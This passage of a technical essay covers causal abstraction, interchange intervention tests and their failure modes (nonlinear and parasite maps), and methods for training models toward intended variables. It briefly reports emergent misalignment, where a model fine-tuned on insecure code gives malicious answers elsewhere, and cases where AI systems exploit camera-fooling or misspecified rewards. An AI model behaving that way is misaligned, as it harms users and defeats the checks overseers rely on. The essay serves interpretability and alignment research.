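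Reaching the end of the level and touching the coin also coincided throughout training, and moving some coins was enough to separate them. This worked because the game's reward depended on the coin itself. The same fix for the vault would require correct labels for cases that fool the labellers. Better cameras would make these cases rarer, but a system that models the cameras better than its designers do may find new ones. The weather reporter's developers had the same problem because they had no measurement of sunshine.

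John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that the inputs to a person's utility function are hidden variables in that person's model of the world. People care about diamonds, forests and the happiness of their friends, which they infer from what they see. An agent with a different model may have no variables that correspond to these. Some of a person's variables may also correspond to nothing in the world, as when someone wants a dead relative's spirit to be at peace. If Wentworth is right, every parent of the utility in an intended graph is a variable in the designer's model, and drawing the graph doesn't ensure that the agent's model contains it.

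Kori and Russo argue that the agent's variables need to match the designer's only up to changes that preserve the task. If a robot's model stores the red block where another model stores the blue one, the difference is harmless as long as the robot's actions are relabelled to match. In the example with the dots, an exact translation exists, but someone has to find it. If an agent represents only total cholesterol, or only what the cameras show, no translation exists, because different values of the designer's variable look the same to the agent.

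### Whether learners converge on the same variables

Wentworth is also the main proponent of an optimistic answer, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the world itself favours certain summaries, so that very different learners will end up with much the same high-level variables. In 2025, he and David Lorell published theorems about when this must happen. The central argument is short. Suppose the value of a human variable Λ can be read off from either of two separate parts of the world, X1 and X2, so that

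$$\Lambda=f(X_1)=h(X_2)$$

Suppose also that the agent's variable M accounts for all the dependence between the two parts, so X1 and X2 are independent given M. Then f(X1) and h(X2) are also independent given M. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Λ therefore has only one possible value once M is known, so the agent's variable determines the human's.

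An animal's species is a good example, because either of two tissue samples reveals it. An agent whose model explains why the samples are correlated must represent the species in some form. The argument requires the two learners to agree about the distribution of X1 and X2, but not about anything hidden. It doesn't apply to the dots, because a dot's horizontal position can't be inferred from its vertical position, so the rotated axes remain as good as the original ones. A real diamond leaves traces in many places, such as its weight and the way it bends light, which gives some hope that the argument applies to the vault. I expect it to work less well for helpfulness, because the benefits of advice may appear in only one place, and much later.

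Measurements of trained networks give the hypothesis some support. In 2024, Huh and colleagues measured whether different networks place the same items close together. By this measure, more capable vision models were more similar to each other, and more capable language models were more similar to vision models, even though the language models had learned only from text. The similarity between language and vision models was still only about 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1. In 2025, Jha and colleagues translated between the internal representations of different text models without any matched examples, which would be impossible if the representations had no common structure.

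Networks that agree with each other may still differ from people. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that patterns invisible to people indicated a different class from the visible object. They labelled each image by its hidden pattern, so the labels looked wrong to a person, but networks trained on these images classified ordinary photographs fairly well. The hidden patterns are therefore real features of photographs that are useful to networks but absent from human descriptions. The similarity measurements also use ordinary data, in which a diamond and a picture of a diamond rarely occur without each other, so they are weak evidence about what happens after the data distribution shifts.

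### Variables as a frame of reference

Some researchers who use causal models to study agents accept that variables depend on the observer, but deny that this counts against causal models in particular. On their view, a set of variables is a frame of reference, and each variable needs procedures for measuring and setting it. Once these procedures are fixed, causal claims are objective, because anyone who sets the same variables and measures the same outcomes will find the same distribution.

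Suppose a sprinkler should run only when there is a violet cube on the lawn. Someone puts out a cube painted with a fine mixture of red and blue. It looks violet to a person but not to the sensor, so the sprinkler stays off and the grass dies. The person and the sensor used different measuring procedures, so "the cube is violet" named two different variables. Testing the sensor on a few painted cubes would have exposed the difference, and the researchers expect such checks to be enough in most practical cases. They concede that the problem could become serious with superintelligent systems.

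They add that the problem affects every language. An English instruction to keep the diamond in the vault also depends on what the listener takes "diamond" to mean, and people may expect more of a causal graph only because its formal notation looks as though a machine could use it directly. The comparison seems right. A graph even has an advantage over English, because it requires the designer to ask how each variable could be set, and that question exposes the ambiguity in total cholesterol and in helpfulness. But the reply doesn't provide procedures for setting or measuring the variables. The designer can check on the diamond only by looking at the video, and the thief's picture passes that check.

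## Checking a trained network against the intended graph

Observing an agent's behaviour seldom establishes what causal model it has. A designer with access to the network's internal states can also change a state directly and compare the result with the intended graph's prediction. Making that prediction requires knowing the variable's true value for each test input, so the method is better suited to checking a variable such as a coin's position than whether a diamond is present when the camera monitoring it has been hacked.

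A network has to meet the standard of causal abstraction. It implements a causal graph if interventions on its states have the same effects as the matching interventions on the graph's variables.

### Swapping one state between two inputs

Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c, and always gets the right answer. Researchers think it follows a graph that first computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c, and that an internal state h carries S. To test this, they run the network on a source input, 4, 5, 6, and record h. They then run it on a base input, 1, 2, 3, but overwrite h with the recorded value. In the graph, this sets S to 9 and leaves c at 3, so the predicted output is 12. This procedure is called an interchange intervention, and the network matches the graph on this test if it outputs 12.

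Suppose instead that the network stores a in h, stores b + c somewhere else, and adds the two. It still gets every sum right, but after the swap it outputs 4 + (2 + 3) = 9, not 12. Its output matches the graph's only when the source and the base have the same b, which happens in 10% of pairs if the digits are random. The share of pairs that match is called the interchange intervention accuracy, or match rate.

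Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, state the general condition. Let V be a variable in the graph C, and let H be the part of the network N that is supposed to carry it. The graph is a causal abstraction of the network, as far as V is concerned, if for every base x and source x′

$$\mathcal{C}_{V\leftarrow V(x')}(x)=\mathcal{N}_{H\leftarrow H(x')}(x)$$

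where the subscript means that V or H takes the value it has on the source.

A tester can't try every pair of inputs, so the match rate depends on which pairs they choose. Suppose they are checking whether an internal state in a CoinRun agent encodes the coin's location. The intended graph predicts that swapping in that state from a source level will send the agent to where the coin was in that level. If the tester draws levels from a training set with 99% of coins at the end, an agent that always runs to the end will match in 99% of pairs. The test is informative only if it includes many pairs in which the swap should change the agent's route.

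An average match rate also doesn't show where the mismatches are. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to evaluate "(P and Q) or R" and found a state that seemed to carry the final answer, with a match rate of about 0.78. They then grouped together inputs that could swap this state without a mismatch. This gave two groups, one where P and Q were both true and one where they weren't. Swaps within a group nearly always matched and swaps between groups often failed, as one would expect if the state carried only R. Such a state would have a match rate of about 0.81 if P, Q and R were each true half the time.

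### Training a network to match

The same comparison can serve as a training loss. In interchange intervention training, the developer assigns each variable of the graph to a part of the network, performs swaps during training, and penalizes the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_{x,\,x'}\text{Loss}\big(\mathcal{C}_{V\leftarrow V(x')}(x),\;\mathcal{N}_{H\leftarrow H(x')}(x)\big)$$

If this loss is zero over all pairs, the graph is a causal abstraction of the network. The method requires a graph that predicts the output after each swap, and an intended graph does this once its tables are filled in.

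The smallest example from Geiger and colleagues is a network with two internal states that computes "A and B". It outputs "true" when the states add up to more than 1. The network was right on all four inputs, but when one state was swapped for its value on another input, the output matched the graph in only 26 of 32 cases (81.25%). The first state was 0.45 when only A was true, and the second was 0.5 when only B was true. Copying the first state from the "A only" input into the "B only" input therefore gave a sum of 0.95 and the output "false", though under the graph it should be "true". A single training step on one such swap raised the match rate to 100% without changing the network's answers on the four ordinary inputs.

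No ordinary input puts this network in the state (0.45, 0.5). Interventions on larger networks can also create states that never arise in normal use, and a network's response to those states may be weak evidence of how it usually works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proposes a way to train the swap to keep the resulting states closer to normal ones.

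A larger experiment used images of four handwritten digits in a square. The top left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. During training, some digits never appeared in some positions (there was no 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, for instance), and the test images broke this pattern. The graph has one variable for the value of each digit:

| Training method | Correct on test images | Match rate in training | Match rate on test images |
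|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Also predict each digit from the network's states | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Add images with swapped digits | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange, same position only | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| Interchange, between any positions | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| Interchange between any positions, and predict each digit | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |

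The network trained with swaps in the same position passed the check almost perfectly in training but failed it after the shift. Swapping between positions prevented this failure, presumably because it taught the network that a 3 means the same thing wherever it appears. A graph with four separate variables doesn't include that fact, so the developer has to add it.

The gains were smaller on other tasks. In a grid-world task that requires following instructions, ordinary training never produced the right sequence of actions when the sequence involved a new direction. Interchange training got 0.26% right, and 14.72% when the network also had to predict the graph's variables. In a third task, on logical relations between sentences, adding edited examples to the training data gave perfect answers but a very low match rate, so checking only the answers would have wrongly suggested that the network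 followed the graph.

The developer also has to decide which part of the network should represent which variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) builds a causal graph into a network that forecasts blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, and notes that different assignments can give different results.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

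In a network that has had only ordinary training, nobody has assigned parts to variables, and a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore search for a map from the network's states to new coordinates, one of which carries the variable. The most common method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the state space that maximizes the match rate. Some researchers treat a high match rate as conclusive. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, takes it to mean that the network faithfully implements the causal hypothesis.

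Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise the main objection. A rotation is a linear map, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires linearity. They prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
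- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The theorem depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since each state identifies its input, the map can look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input and write it into a separate coordinate. When a tester changes this coordinate, the inverse map can pick a state that leads to the output the algorithm would give. The map itself supplies the algorithm's values, and the network contributes little beyond keeping the inputs distinct. By this theorem, a designer who allowed such maps could match the intended graph to a CoinRun agent that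 has learned only to reach the wall, provided that every test level had its coin at the end.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed in experiments that such maps can be learned. In one task, a language model reads a story in which Kristi gives Juana a mango and has to complete the sentence "Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, they matched the algorithm perfectly to networks of every size they tried, even untrained networks with random weights. They also matched it, less accurately, to two small trained models that never learned the task.

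In another experiment, the researchers knew which algorithm each network used because they had built it in with interchange intervention training. Some networks computed "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", and others computed the equivalent "Q and (P or R)". With linear maps, from the second layer on, the algorithm a network used matched it almost perfectly, while the other algorithm matched in about 75% of cases for the first kind of network and 65% for the second. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms matched both kinds of network almost perfectly.

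### Testing the map on unfamiliar inputs

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues reran the names experiment with one set of names for fitting the map and a separate set for testing it. The nonlinear map now failed on the random network but still matched perfectly on the trained one, where a linear map also did reasonably well. The original experiment had also used new sentences for testing, but with the same names, so an ordinary held-out test set did not reveal the problem.

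*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) builds a reply on this. It accepts that with unrestricted maps every network implements every algorithm, and allows that this still counts as implementation, since the map does give a tester control over the network. But it denies that every implementation explains what a network does, because a good explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces (both pairs alike, or both different). If the child really judges "same" or "different" for each pair and then compares the judgements, the child should also succeed when one of the pairs is arrows. A child who fails with arrows was using a narrower method. An answer key makes no prediction about arrows, because it has no entries for them.

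The paper compares the theorem to Richens and Everitt's theorem on robust agents, which also guarantees a matching structure without showing how the network represents it.

This reply implies that a designer should fit the map on some levels and test it on levels that differ in kind, with new backgrounds, layouts and coin positions. The test covers only the differences the designer anticipated.

### Linear maps can mislead too

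The other obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In the names task, the match rate of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, which suggests they detect something real. Sutter and colleagues find this persuasive but say they can't justify it formally. However, some networks store information in ways that no linear map can isolate.

A year later, the follow-up paper *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linearity is not enough. It studies the addition of two-digit numbers, and its proposed graph has a variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying the variable's value from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81.

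A simplified network shows how this can happen without the variable playing any part in the sum. Suppose one state, d, records whether there is a carry (1 or 0), but nothing later in the network uses it. Another state, t, holds the tens digit of the answer, which the network has worked out by some other route. A tester chooses the new coordinates

$$u=d,\qquad v=t-d$$

and swaps u while keeping v. In the sum 27 + 64, v is 9 − 1 = 8. The source has no carry, so u becomes 0. Converting back gives t = u + v = 8, and the network outputs 81. The match is perfect for every pair, although in normal operation d affects nothing. The map itself has connected d to t. With v = t − 3d, the same swap would produce 61, so the network would match a nonsensical algorithm in which a carry is worth three tens.

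Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a match a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever one direction in the state space separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, holds for rotations. Rotations had failed to locate the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, but a slightly more flexible linear map found it. When the researchers deleted the two dimensions it used, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed those dimensions for addition, but not proof, because networks sometimes compensate for deleted parts. As in the simplified network, the map could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten.

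They also made up a rule that no competent speaker follows, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are". Using linear maps, they found this "variable" in a language model as well. That false match does no harm, because nobody would propose the rule as an explanation. A false match for the carry is more worrying because a researcher would expect to find a carry.

Deleting the state is therefore a useful second test. If the state carries the coin's location and the agent's route depends on it, the agent should stop fetching displaced coins once the state is deleted. If the agent still fetches them, the match probably came from the map.

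Other recent papers describe limits on what any such test can show. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is represented, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the map between a network and a given causal model is not unique. *SIFT* (2026), which studies whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, proves that no test restricted to a set of interventions can distinguish two mechanisms that respond identically to all of them. A passed check therefore shows only that the network and the graph agree on the variables and inputs tested, under the map the tester used.

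### Using internal variables to predict errors

A match found on familiar inputs may still be informative about unfamiliar ones. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by trying to predict which of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers would be right after the inputs changed in a way that should not have mattered. They mostly used graphs that earlier research had already matched to language models.

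The best method, counterfactual simulation, performs an interchange intervention for each new input. It copies the state that carries the graph's variable from the new input into several familiar inputs that the model got right, and checks whether the outputs match the graph's predictions. If they do, the model has probably computed the variable properly, and the method predicts that the model will answer the new input correctly. The comparison methods were the model's own confidence and a classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's state at the end of the prompt.

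The table gives one shift from each of the five tasks. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Where a method had several versions, the table shows the best.

| Task | Change in the inputs | Confidence | Classifier | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
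| Who received the object? | Language of the names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts | Examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam | Distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction | Wording of the prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten shifts tested and improved on earlier methods by about 14% on average. It had no such advantage on familiar inputs. In the price task, the classifier scored 0.955 on familiar inputs and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, but after the currency changed, the classifier fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856. Many of the model's internal features correlate with correct answers on familiar inputs. The features that still correlated with them after the shift were mostly those that affect the answer. Similarly, a reward model that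 uses the intended causes should remain accurate when correlates change.

When the names were in another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%, so its usual mechanism had evidently failed on some inputs. These results therefore don't show that a match usually holds after a shift, but the method can identify the inputs where the mechanism fails. A designer could use it to raise an alert when an agent stops computing the coin's location.

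Huang and colleagues found that some states in early layers had high match rates but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The advantage was also small for the exam questions, which range from law to algebra and share little beyond their format, so the graph covered only a small part of what the model does. The method predicts correct answers in tasks with a known solution, but nobody has yet shown that it can predict which goal an agent will pursue.

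### Removing a concept during training

Interchange intervention training adds structure that the designer wants. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced a method that works from the other side by removing concepts the designer doesn't want. In concept ablation fine-tuning, researchers first look for directions in a language model's state space that correspond to recognisable concepts, and mark the unwanted ones. They then train the model further on a new task while deleting those directions. For a state h and an unwanted direction v of length 1, the network continues with

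$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

which has no component along v. Since the model can't use the concept to do better on the training task, training has to improve its performance in some other way. The training data stay the same, and the researchers need no examples from the conditions in which they want the model to behave well.

One test of the method concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Deleting the unwanted directions during training reduced these answers by a factor of ten without lowering performance on the training task. The method also worked on two multiple-choice tasks in which an unintended cue correlated with the right answer.

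Parasite features are less of a problem for this evidence than for a match rate, because the researchers judged the method by how the models behaved outside the training distribution. But someone still has to recognise the unwanted concept, and the network has to represent it separately from the intended one. If a CoinRun network had a single direction for "the coin by the end wall", deleting it would hide both the coin and the wall from the network.
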